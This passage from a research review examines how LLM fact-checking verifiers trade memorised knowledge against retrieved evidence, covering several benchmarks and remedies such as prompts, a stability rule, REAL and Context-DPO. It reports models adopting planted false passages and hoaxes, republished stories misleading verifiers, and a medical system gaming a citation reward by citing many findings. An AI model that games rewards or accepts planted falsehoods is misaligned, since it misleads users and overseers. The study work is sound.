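Sun and colleagues conclude that models tend to accept new knowledge more readily than they revise wrong beliefs. They base this on the odds that a model changes its verdict, which are c / (1 − c) for a correction rate c. For GPT-4o-mini's uncertain verdicts, they report odds of 9.23 on recent claims and 0.35 on the older claims in the main test. But their correction rates, 68.25% and 57.59%, give odds of 2.15 and 1.36, a much smaller gap.

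The correction rates for confident errors don't support a general rule either. Llama3-8B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o-mini corrected a far larger share of these errors on recent claims than on older ones. The rates for DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-7B differed little, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4 corrected a smaller share on recent claims.

A program that answered "supported" whenever it saw a passage would make no errors on this test, so Llama3-8B's low error rate of 2.7% may not reflect skill at verification. Its other results are compatible with a habit of answering "supported". On the main test, refutations made up more than 59% of its confident correct verdicts. A verifier that always switched to "supported" would have lost all of these refutations and kept at most 41% of the verdicts, and Llama3-8B kept 30%. Such a verifier would also have corrected its errors only on true claims, which could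 explain why Llama3-8B corrected only 31% of its confident errors on the main test.

This doesn't prove that Llama3-8B ignored the content of the passages. One test would be to pair recent false claims with accurate evidence, since a verifier that ignored the content would accept all of those claims. Another would be to pair true claims with unrelated passages.

The high error rates are also hard to interpret, because some of the passages don't establish the claim. One claim is that Myanmar's military government ended the country's four-year state of emergency and announced an election for December 2025. Its passage mentions the planned election but not the state of emergency. Another claim is that Chelsea beat Paris Saint-Germain 3–0 in the final of the 2025 Club World Cup. Its passage names the teams, the stadium and the date, but not the winner. A third passage, about a ceasefire in Lebanon,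 mentions neither the hostage video nor the air strike in Gaza that its claim reports.

A careful reader would answer "not enough information" in all three cases, but PAVE didn't allow that answer here either. A model that demanded proof of every part of a claim might therefore have answered "refuted" because it had no better option. Such strictness may explain part of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 73.6%, but how much depends on how many of the 3,995 passages are incomplete, which Sun and colleagues don't report.

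The confidence figures also suggest that remembered facts were not the main obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected slightly more of its confident errors than of its uncertain ones. If remembered facts had been the main obstacle, confident errors should have been harder to correct, as they were for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini.

Phi-4 gave the same wrong verdict in all ten runs on 95% of the recent claims it was scored on, although its training data can't have covered the events. Only about a third of its errors on older claims were that consistent. The most likely explanation is that Phi-4 rejects claims by default when its training data doesn't cover the events. This default can block accurate evidence as effectively as a false memory can, but adding a newer fact to the training data would correct only the false memory.

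### False evidence accepted

Lai and Huang found the opposite error using FutureBench, which pairs questions about news events with passages that are true, false or missing the answer. The results here come from 1,802 questions about events between November 2024 and April 2026, after the six models' knowledge cutoffs. In the baseline prompt, Lai and Huang let the models use both the passage and their own knowledge, warned that the passage might be wrong, and told them to give the answer they believed correct if the two conflicted.

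| Model | Right with no passage | False answer adopted | Right with a true passage | Abstained when the passage lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.8% | 94.1% | 86.6% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.3% | 93.4% | 82.7% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.6% | 92.0% | 86.9% | 59.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.8% | 88.8% | 82.0% | 64.4% |
| o4-mini | 10.0% | 80.5% | 86.2% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% | 71.6% | 71.6% | 80.9% |

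The models followed false passages about as often as true ones, but most of them abstained on at least half of the passages that lacked an answer. They could often detect whether a passage answered the question, but not whether the answer was true.

Parametric knowledge helped the models reject false answers about older events. GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7% of the false answers about events before its training cutoff, less than half its rate for recent events. o4-mini adopted 33.9% of the false answers about events before its cutoff.

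Lack of knowledge seems to explain much of this difference. On the older questions, GPT-5.1 adopted 33.1% of the false answers when it had answered correctly without a passage and 76.4% when it hadn't. The second figure is still below its 92.0% on recent events, perhaps because a model often remembers something about an older event even when it can't recall the details.

Most of these errors don't count as over-following, because the models had so few correct answers to abandon. The models also had little reason to doubt a single plausible news report, and a human reader would be in much the same position. People can usually check who published a report and whether anyone else has confirmed it, but Lai and Huang's passages named no source and were shown without other reports. The 72% to 94% range is therefore best read as describing a system that retrieves one false document and has nothing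 to compare it with.

Some questions about recent events have answers that were available before the events. One, prompted by news from April 2026, asks which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022. Another asks when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, and o4-mini gave the right date, 14 October 2025, without being given a retrieved passage. Researchers therefore can't tell from an event's date whether a model already knows the answer, and have to check each question separately.

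Lai and Huang examined 31 recent cases in which o4-mini had answered correctly without the passage but gave a false answer under a prompt that made the passage its main source. They asked the model again with instructions to state its own background knowledge and assess whether the passage agreed. It still gave the false answer in 27 cases. Its explanations didn't mention the earlier correct answer or any conflict with the passage, and some of the longer ones included arguments for the false claim.

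### How the same model can be stubborn and credulous

PAVE and FutureBench both tested DeepSeek-V3. In PAVE, the model rejected 42.8% of true recent claims after receiving accurate evidence. In FutureBench, it adopted 93.4% of false answers about recent events. It had almost no parametric knowledge of the events in either test, so the strength of that knowledge can't explain the difference.

The form of the verification task probably explains part of why models override evidence about recent events. A question such as "Who won the final?" assumes that a final took place and somebody won, so a model with no information about the match has no answer to compete with the one in the retrieved passage. The claim "Chelsea won the final" does not require that assumption, so the same model can treat the claim as false before it processes any evidence, and may then keep that verdict even if the evidence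 supports the claim.

The passages also differ in how fully they address the claim. Lai and Huang checked automatically that each passage, true or false, contained the answer it was meant to support. Some of PAVE's passages leave part of the claim open, and this gap can keep a verifier that already leans towards "refuted" at that verdict. A false report that covers every detail of a claim may therefore change a model's verdict more easily than a true report that covers half of them.

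In the Brackwater example, suppose retrieval finds a genuine notice that the road beside the grain store is closed after an incident. The notice doesn't mention a fire, so the verifier may wrongly refute the claim. If retrieval instead finds an invented story about a fire at the library that gives the time and the number of fire engines, the verifier, with the same memory, may accept a false claim about the library.

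To separate the two explanations, researchers could turn FutureBench's questions into claims, keep the same passages and allow all three verdicts. If the models then rejected many true claims despite complete passages, the form of the task would be responsible. If they accepted nearly all the true claims, PAVE's incomplete evidence and its two labels would be the better explanation.

### Failing to search and overriding what was found

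In January 2026, after American forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, WIRED reported that ChatGPT denied it had happened. The case is an obvious candidate for override, because the model's training data would have described Maduro as a president in office. But the same denial could arise in three ways:

- The system didn't search, so the denial was a closed-book verdict and there was no evidence to override.
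- It searched but found only older pages about Maduro, so the denial agreed with the evidence it had.
- It found reports of the capture and denied it anyway, which would be override.

The reply alone doesn't show which of these happened. Finding out requires a record of the searches and the pages they returned. The first two are more likely than usual after a sudden event, because a model may not search for something it judges impossible, and searches in the first hours may return mostly older pages.

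Results for a whole system have the same ambiguity. Yang and colleagues gave two models web search and retested them on the claims they had got wrong without it. GPT-4o corrected 52.6% of its errors and Moonshot-V1, a Chinese model, corrected 60.1%. The remaining errors could have come from poor searches, missing pages or evidence that the models found but rejected. The researchers didn't retest the claims the models had already got right, so they couldn't tell whether search results would have changed any correct verdicts to incorrect ones.

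Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, developed a way to separate these causes. Their October 2026 study, known as TREK, uses 144 questions whose answers change quickly. When a system gives a wrong answer, the method works through these steps:

1. Check whether the search results contained the information needed to answer. If they didn't, decide whether the search terms were at fault or whether good search terms failed to bring up the right page.
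2. Give the model only the documents that contain the answer, and ask again. If it still fails, it can't interpret the evidence.
3. If it succeeds, ask once more with those documents and the others from the search. If it now fails, the other documents have distracted it.

With search, GPT-5.4 answered the most questions correctly (70.1%), followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (64.6%). In 88.9% of the GPT-5.4 failures that Hu and colleagues analysed, the model answered incorrectly despite having the necessary evidence, either from its own search or supplied in the rerun. Search problems contributed to 27.8%. For Gemini, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. They add up to more than 100% because one failure can have both causes. According to Hu and colleagues, conflicting documents distracted the models in most of the failures where the evidence was available.

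The samples are small. The percentages and the published significance tests fit 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, although about 43 and 51 of their answers were marked wrong. The researchers excluded marking errors, which probably account for most of the difference. In 76% of those errors, the correct answer had changed since annotators recorded it.

Distraction is different from simple override. A model that passes the second step has answered correctly when given only the evidence, so its memory didn't prevent it from using that evidence. Memory could still influence which document the model follows when several disagree. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually kept its remembered answer when one passage supported that answer and another contradicted it. For recent events, such support is common because old web pages and old training data often contain the same outdated fact.

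Another experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that this isn't the main problem. They gave GPT-5.4 mini fixed sets of documents that always included the right ones, and varied the other documents.

| Documents added to the right ones | GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages answering a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| The same mixture plus republished and invented reports, with web addresses shown | 43.1% |
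| The same documents with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages, which were the most likely to agree with the model's memory, lowered accuracy by only about six points. Newer pages that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the whole world, lowered it much more, and false reports or old news with a new date lowered it further still. The model's memory would not usually contain the wrong answers in these other sources, especially the invented ones.

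The model seems to have relied heavily on dates and web addresses to choose between documents. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of the correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the web addresses of correct and unreliable pages lowered it by 23.6 points. Using a date or a publisher's name to settle a disagreement is sensible, and human fact-checkers do it, but it means that anyone who republishes an old story as new can mislead a verifier.

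A poor search tool can also make a model less accurate than it is without search. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of the 144 questions correctly from memory, since its knowledge extends to August 2025 and 91 of the questions refer to that year. Its accuracy rose to 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool, but fell to 41.0% with Tavily, a commercial search service for AI systems, and to 36.1% with the search engine DuckDuckGo.

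Hu and colleagues don't report whether the models' wrong answers with search matched their answers without it. That comparison would show how many failures could be due to parametric knowledge overriding the retrieved evidence, although a model might also have taken a matching answer from an outdated page.

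## Ways to make a verifier follow the right source

Researchers have tried to change how a verifier weighs its parametric knowledge against retrieved evidence by rewording its instructions, using a separate rule to choose between its answers, and training it further. Some of these methods make the verdict follow the retrieved passages even when the passages are false, while others help the verifier reject passages that contradict its parametric knowledge.

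### Whether a verdict should follow false evidence

Deng and colleagues hold that a verdict should depend on the evidence cited for it. The best argument for this is that readers can inspect evidence but not a model's memory, which has no date, author or link. Someone who opens a cited page may notice that it is a hoax or a year out of date, and discount the verdict. Errors are also easier to fix when verdicts depend on evidence, because an editor can remove a bad page from the collection much more easily than a single false fact from a model's parameters.

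The opposing argument is that one retrieved page may be far weaker evidence than everything the model learned in training, and that many readers will never open the page. The danger is clearest in medicine. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions from expert reviews of clinical trials. Each question asks whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, and comes with the trials that answer it. The researchers then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the trials with an invented word such as "blirbex", a different medical treatment, an everyday object such as a SIM card, or a toxic or illegal substance such as mustard gas or heroin.

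Without the trials, the nine models tested, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered "uncertain" more often for the replacements than for the real treatments. With the trials, they answered much as they had for the real treatments. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, no model's average rate of "uncertain" rose by 13 percentage points or more. In up to 80% of responses about toxic substances, the reasoning expressed no doubt. One response accounted for the SIM card by describing it as a flat and possibly absorbable material.

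The altered trials changed how one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, internally represented the word "toaster". After about six mentions, a small classifier that Mo and colleagues had trained to separate treatments from objects consistently labelled the word a treatment. Inserting "toaster" into random sentences from other trials didn't have this effect.

A clinician would question a trial that reported good results from mustard gas, but a fact-checking system that returned "supported" would make the claim seem more credible.

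The experiment doesn't settle the dispute, though, because the questions begin with "Given these studies", so a model that reports what the altered trials found has answered correctly. Mo and colleagues decline to prescribe how models should treat all such evidence, and they acknowledge that the boundary between faithfulness and safety is unclear. It is unclear because a model can't distinguish "blirbex" from a drug that regulators approved after the model's knowledge cutoff, so a verifier that rejected the blirbex trials would also reject trials of every new drug. The models were right to trust the evidence on blirbex, but they should not have treated heroin in nearly the same way.

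A system could avoid part of the conflict by reporting separately which verdict the evidence warrants and whether the evidence is believable. Readers could check a verdict such as "Refuted by the only page found, which looks unreliable", and it would also warn them about the source. But a system limited to the usual three labels can't include that warning, and in most tests of remedies only one answer counts as correct.

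### Telling the model which source to trust

The cheapest remedy is a better prompt. Lai and Huang designed FutureBench to isolate the effect of the prompt. About half of its 3,629 questions concern events between January 2020 and April 2024, before the knowledge cutoffs of the five models tested on them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model the question without a passage, and record whether it knows the answer.
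2. Have another model, Gemini 3 Flash, write three passages of similar length in the style of a news report. One supports the true answer, one supports a planted false answer, and one leaves the question open.
3. Show the model the same question and passage under different prompts.
4. Classify each response as the true answer, the planted answer, another wrong answer or an abstention.

Lai and Huang compared the baseline prompt, which favours the model's own belief when the sources conflict, with two others:

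- The checking prompt tells the model to verify that the passage is sufficient, consistent and trustworthy, then to answer mainly from the passage or abstain. The model may use its own knowledge to spot obvious contradictions.
- The knowledge-first prompt warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and gives the model's own knowledge precedence. If the model knows nothing about the topic, it may use the passage cautiously.

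The table gives the results for the older events as percentages. The knowledge-first column combines the published rates for questions the model could answer without a passage and questions it couldn't.

| Model | False answers adopted, baseline | False answers adopted, checking | False answers adopted, knowledge-first | Right with a true passage, baseline | Right with a true passage, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
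| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 22.0 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 25.2 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 52.7 | 77.4 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 64.1 | 82.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 66.0 | 84.2 | 65.8 |

Every model did worse when the prompt asked for a check, whether the passage was true or false. For example, when asked whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department, o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra under the baseline prompt, even though the passage named Julian Castro. Under the checking prompt, it answered Castro. The same change of prompt moved 599 of GPT-5.1's answers to the planted falsehood, including 552 that had been correct, and moved only 13 away from it.

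With true passages, the models lost correct answers mostly by abstaining. On 186 questions, GPT-5.1 went from answering correctly with either passage to abstaining with the true one and accepting the false one. The automatic checks only looked for the wording of the answer, so some true passages may not have fully answered their question. That could explain some abstentions, but not why the model accepted the false passages.

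The instruction to answer from the passage seems to have led the models to adopt more false answers. In a comparison on later events, Lai and Huang told the models to prefer the passage without checking it, and all five adopted more false answers than under the baseline prompt. The checking prompt led to fewer false answers than this passage-first prompt, but the difference was tiny for o4-mini, which adopted 95.6% with the checking prompt, 97.3% with the passage-first prompt and 82.3% with the baseline. The prompts also differ in other wording, so the comparison can't fully isolate the effect of either instruction.

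The knowledge-first prompt restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost (98.9%), and between 82.5% and 94.7% of those lost by the other four models. These figures overstate the prompt's effect, because the models had already given those answers under a baseline that also favoured their own beliefs. The fall in false answers from that baseline is a better measure of what the new prompt added. For GPT-5.1, the rate fell from 42.7% to 22.0%. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than a percentage point in every model.

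That stable accuracy shows that the models still learned from true passages. GPT-5.1 answered 78% of the questions correctly without a passage and about 92% with a true one. But its failures without a passage include both wrong answers and abstentions, so the improvement doesn't show how often a true passage corrected a mistake.

The knowledge-first prompt instructs the model to treat a passage that contradicts its knowledge as likely to be wrong, which in effect tells a model with a mistaken memory to override the evidence. A verifier whose stored knowledge has Owen Pryce as mayor would therefore have to dismiss the June article about Ines Lind. The prompt suits claims about past events that are settled, but a verifier can't always identify which facts have changed since its training. The prompt also helps less when the model has no relevant knowledge. Even with the prompt, o4-mini adopted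 75.2% of the false answers on recent events.

More elaborate prompts make the model compare the two sources in stages. In *Micro-Act* (Huo, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model first writes down what it knows, then compares this with the passage, splitting any comparison that is too complex into smaller ones. On a sample from ConflictBank, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 5.4% with a plain prompt to 22.3%, while the best earlier prompting method reached 15.4%. On a second collection, KRE, it rose from 43.8% to 59.5%. The method helped the model resist false passages, but the model still got more than three quarters of the ConflictBank questions wrong. The scores also don't show whether the method would make a model reject accurate corrections.

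Mo and colleagues tried two similar ideas on their altered trials. They either showed two small models the models' own closed-book answers next to the evidence or had Gemini 2.5 Flash flag implausible evidence first. Both methods made the models slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to accept the trials. The results probably differ from those on FutureBench because a model has learned a rival answer about Biden's nominee, but when asked how heroin compares with a standard treatment in a particular trial, it has reasons for doubt and no learned result to use instead.

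### Choosing the more stable verdict

A prompt applies the same policy to every claim. Sun and colleagues instead choose a source for each claim by testing whether the evidence makes the verifier's output more or less consistent. Their rule works as follows:

1. Run the verifier K times on the claim alone, and record the probability p that it gives to "true" in each run. They mostly used K = 5.
2. Do the same with the claim and the evidence.
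3. For each set of runs, calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of how much the probabilities disagree.
4. Subtract the divergence with evidence from the divergence without it.
5. If the result is at or below a threshold τ, return the closed-book verdict. Otherwise return the verdict with evidence.

The divergence uses binary entropy, which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5:

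H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

JSD = H(mean of the K probabilities) − mean of the K entropies

Δ = JSD(claim alone) − JSD(claim with evidence)

The divergence is 0 when all the runs give the same probability, because its two terms are then equal. It grows as the probabilities differ more. Sun and colleagues used held-out claims to set τ between −0.08 and −0.06, so the verifier follows the evidence when there is a tie.

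In an invented example, a verifier checks the true claim that Owen Pryce was mayor of Brackwater in 2025. Without evidence, it gives "true" a probability of 0.9 in all five runs. After retrieval returns a garbled page naming Ines Lind, the probabilities become 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.42.

JSD(claim alone) = H(0.9) − H(0.9) = 0

JSD(claim with evidence) = H(0.42) − 0.469 = 0.981 − 0.469 = 0.512

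Δ = 0 − 0.512 = −0.512

This is below the threshold, so the system keeps the correct closed-book verdict. But if the page were a fluent hoax, all five probabilities might be 0.1. Both divergences and Δ would then be 0, so the system would follow the hoax. The rule detects evidence that confuses the verifier, so it can miss false evidence that is clear. It also treats five runs at 0.5 as completely stable, although the verifier is undecided in every one.

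The rule worked as intended in two real cases. One claim was that high school students arrested on campus are less likely to graduate. The retrieved text was about a different relationship, how often dropouts are arrested. GPT-4o-mini's divergence rose from 0.0011 without the text to 0.2239 with it, so the system kept the closed-book verdict, "supported". On a claim about trade agreements and jobs, the evidence reduced the divergence from 0.1438 to 0.0165, so the system followed the evidence and corrected its verdict from "refuted" to "supported".

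If a model's probabilities aren't available, the system can count the verdicts it gives with and without the evidence, and compare the entropy of the two sets. With five runs and the same threshold, the system uses the model's memory whenever the verdicts with evidence are more evenly split than those without it.

Sun and colleagues tested the rule with false evidence and with accurate evidence, then averaged the two accuracies. The table compares their results with those of the best rival method for each model. The last column shows each model's closed-book accuracy in the main PAVE test. All figures are percentages.

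| Model | With false evidence | With accurate evidence | Average | Best rival's average | Closed-book accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56.8 | 69.1 | 63.0 | 61.5 | 87.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 59.0 | 65.2 | 62.1 | 58.1 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.4 | 67.1 | 61.3 | 61.1 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.1 | 65.0 | 58.1 | 62.2 | 60.0 |
| Phi-4 | 52.4 | 63.6 | 58.0 | 59.6 | 42.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.2 | 63.0 | 57.1 | 50.5 | 14.7 |

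The rule had the best average for four of the six models. For three of those four, the second-best was a simpler method that asks the model whether the evidence is correct and uses the evidence only if the answer is yes.

The comparison omits a verifier that ignores the evidence, whose score would equal its closed-book accuracy whether the evidence was true or false. If the claims in this test resembled those in the main one, Qwen3-32B would do about 25 points better by ignoring the evidence than by applying the rule, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash would also do slightly better. Only Phi-4 and Mistral-7B clearly gain from the rule. Half the evidence in this test is false, a larger share than in most retrieval, so the result doesn't justify discarding documents in practice. But it does make the rule's benefit hard to establish for any model with high closed-book accuracy.

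The rule also can't repair an override, because the two verdicts it chooses between are the same in that case. This applies to every method that selects one of the two, apart from chance differences between runs. Such methods can prevent over-following, but they can also undo a correction from the evidence if they wrongly choose the memory-based verdict.

### Training on missing evidence

To reduce override, a remedy has to change how the verifier responds to the evidence itself. Deng and colleagues do this with a training method called REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), which turns each FEVER claim into two examples:

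- With the full document S, the target is the correct label l\* and the evidence sentences E\*.
- With those sentences removed, which leaves S′ = S \ E\*, the target is "not enough information" (NEI) with no citation.

The training minimises the sum of two penalties:

L = −log P(l\*, E\* | c, S) − log P(NEI, ∅ | c, S′)

Here c is the claim and ∅ means that the verifier cites nothing. Suppose a verifier gives the right label and citations a probability of 0.95 when it has the full document, but abstains with a probability of only 0.05 when the evidence is missing. With natural logarithms, the penalties are 0.05 and 3.00. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the full documents, so it includes only the first penalty, which is too small to change the model much. REAL adds the second penalty, which falls to 0.05 if the model learns to abstain with a probability of 0.95.

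Deleting only the sentences that FEVER's annotators marked as evidence could leave enough other evidence for a verdict, and training would then penalize the model for giving that verdict. To reduce this problem, Deng and colleagues had three other models look for evidence and also deleted the sentences that a majority of them selected.

Llama-3.1-8B was trained on FEVER and tested on all four datasets. In the table, sensitivity is the share of starting accuracy lost after the first deletion of cited sentences.

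| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, REAL | Sensitivity, ordinary fine-tuning | Sensitivity, REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.2% | 95.7% | 10.8% | 99.1% |
| SciFact | 90.0% | 89.4% | 9.8% | 92.2% |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.5% | 74.9% | 3.9% | 95.6% |
| Check-COVID | 87.9% | 88.9% | 9.2% | 92.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which included no examples of abstention, made the verifier less dependent on evidence than the untrained model, whose sensitivity on FEVER was 43.8%. The results therefore don't show how much of REAL's advantage comes from pairing the examples and how much from including any examples of abstention. Ordinary fine-tuning that included some claims labelled "not enough information" would help separate the two effects.

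Deng and colleagues say that the better grounding didn't reduce accuracy. That is true relative to the untrained model, but REAL scored almost ten points lower than ordinary fine-tuning on Climate-FEVER. That dataset consists of isolated sentences from several sources, which may not have fully justified some of the verdicts that REAL missed.

The added evidence sentences mainly improved the citations. On Climate-FEVER, the trained model found 62.6% of the marked evidence with them and 29.5% without them. Its label accuracy there was slightly higher without them (77.4% against 74.9%).

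REAL teaches the verifier to abstain when evidence is missing, but Deng and colleagues didn't test it on evidence that contradicts its memory. The training could produce something like the hypothetical Verifier B, which abstains when it has no relevant passage and returns its remembered verdict when it has a relevant passage. That shortcut would satisfy both parts of the loss on the many FEVER claims where memory is correct. Nothing shows that REAL-trained models use it, but only a substitution test could rule it out.

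The tests also don't include false evidence. A verifier that had learned to depend on its documents would be more likely to accept a hoax page, because training never rewards it for doubting one.

### Training on contradictions

Bi and colleagues train directly on conflicts. Their method, Context-DPO, starts with questions whose passages contain false substitutions, such as the one that makes Željko Komšić president of the United States. For each question they build two responses. The "faithful" one reasons from the altered passage to Komšić, and the "stubborn" one reasons from the real facts to Charles III. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to prefer the faithful response:

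L = −log σ( β log[π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] )

Here x is the passage and question, y₁ is the faithful response and y₂ is the stubborn one. π is the probability the model in training gives a response, and π₀ is the probability the original model gives it. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. The loss falls as the faithful response becomes more likely and the stubborn one less likely.

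The table shows how often models gave the altered passage's answer on the simplest questions, in per cent.

| Model | Original | Best prompt tested | Fine-tuned on faithful responses only | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |

The successful methods train models on evidence that contradicts the expected answer. Longpre and colleagues sharply reduced reliance on memorized answers by adding passages with swapped names to ordinary training, and training on the contrasting Wikipedia edits in VitaminC made verifiers change their verdicts more often. Bi and colleagues later concluded that simple fine-tuning can't teach a model to follow its context, but their fine-tuned models barely changed, which might only mean that the training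 was too light.

Context-DPO clearly reduces override on questions like these. It also trains the model to over-follow, because every conflict in the training data rewards it for following the false passage. A verifier trained this way should accept both the true June article about Lind and the hoax naming Lind as mayor in 2025. Bi and colleagues checked for side effects with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and scores changed by little more than two points. The models answered without any passage, so this shows that they kept their knowledge but doesn't test whether they could still use it to reject a false document. Bi and colleagues still recommend this kind of training as a standard step in developing language models.

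A training set for fact-checking could include both accurate evidence that contradicts the model's wrong memories and false evidence that contradicts its correct ones. But if the passages are equally fluent and name no source, the model can only learn to favour one side or to rely on how confident it is. Dates, publishers and independent reports of the same event would give it a better way to tell the two cases apart.

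Newer methods use reinforcement learning, which generates several answers to the same input and strengthens the ones that earn more reward than the rest. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) applies it to the same question with two contrasting contexts. A model that ignores its context can't be right on both when their answers differ. The algorithm, called GRPO, scores each answer by its advantage:

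A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one answer in four follows the evidence and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0, its advantage is 1.73 and theirs is −0.58. If all four override the evidence, they all get 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that claim. This is most likely to happen with firmly held mistakes, which most need correction. The title of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes this limit.

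Training a model to give better answers doesn't guarantee that it will use evidence better. *GRACE* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with a reward for the final answer alone. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers improved, but its score for reasoning consistently with the context fell from 67.7 to 63.6. When the reward also covered each reasoning step, that score rose to 74.6. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the added reward raised the score by only one to three points. Other language models assigned these scores by reading the reasoning, so the scores don't show what caused the answers.

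*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) examines a similar problem in on-policy distillation, where a model generates answers and learns from a stronger model's feedback on them. It separately measures the model's accuracy on the original document and its response when the crucial evidence is changed. A developer who measured only accuracy could miss that a training method had improved the answers but weakened their link to the evidence.

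### What happens to the explanation

A remedy can improve the verdict without making the explanation more truthful.

| Remedy | Override | Over-following | Truth of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking prompt | Not measured separately | Increases on older events | Not measured in the main test |
| Knowledge-first prompt | Likely to increase when memory is outdated | Decreases, mainly on remembered facts | At risk if the format demands a citation |
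| Stability rule | Can't repair it | May decrease when false evidence causes confusion | The system can record which source it chose |
| REAL | Decreases when evidence is missing; contradictions untested | Untested, but may increase | Citations depend more on the cited sentences |
| Context-DPO | Decreases | Likely to increase | The written reasoning follows the passage; its cause is untested |

The knowledge-first prompt conflicts most obviously with explaining a verdict honestly. Suppose it leads the verifier to reject the hoax about Lind and correctly accept that Pryce was mayor in 2025. The only page available contradicts that verdict, so if the output format still requires a citation, the verifier must misrepresent the page or cite it for something it doesn't support. Lai and Huang avoided this problem in their main test by asking only for the final answer. A fact-checking system that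 relies on the model's memory over the retrieved evidence needs a way to disclose this.

The stability rule makes this easier, since the system chooses between the two verdicts outside the model. When it returns the closed-book verdict, it can label it as coming from memory and leave out the citation. The label is less certain when the system returns the verdict the model reached with evidence, because the model may still have relied on memory. Sun and colleagues didn't evaluate explanations.

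REAL improves citations the most, because deleting the cited sentences usually makes the verifier withdraw its verdict. However, a verifier that used the shortcut would also withdraw its verdict.

Rewarding citations directly encourages a different kind of cheating. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a system for medical reasoning, gives a higher reward to answers grounded in evidence. Its designers had to limit retrieval because the model could otherwise cite many findings for each statement, any of which might support it. Rewarding only the final answer avoids that incentive, but the tests with planted words showed that it doesn't noticeably improve citations.

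These limits favour keeping the two verdicts separate. A system could get a closed-book verdict and a verdict from an evidence-trained verifier in separate conversations, then send disagreements to a person. The claim about Lind and the hoax about 2025 would both be flagged. The system couldn't determine which source was right, but someone who opened the June article and the hoax page probably could. The reviewer's workload would depend on how accurate the model's memory is. If the evidence were accurate and the verifier always followed it, its verdict would differ from Qwen3-32B's closed-book verdict on about one PAVE claim in eight, and from GPT-4o-mini's on more than one in three.
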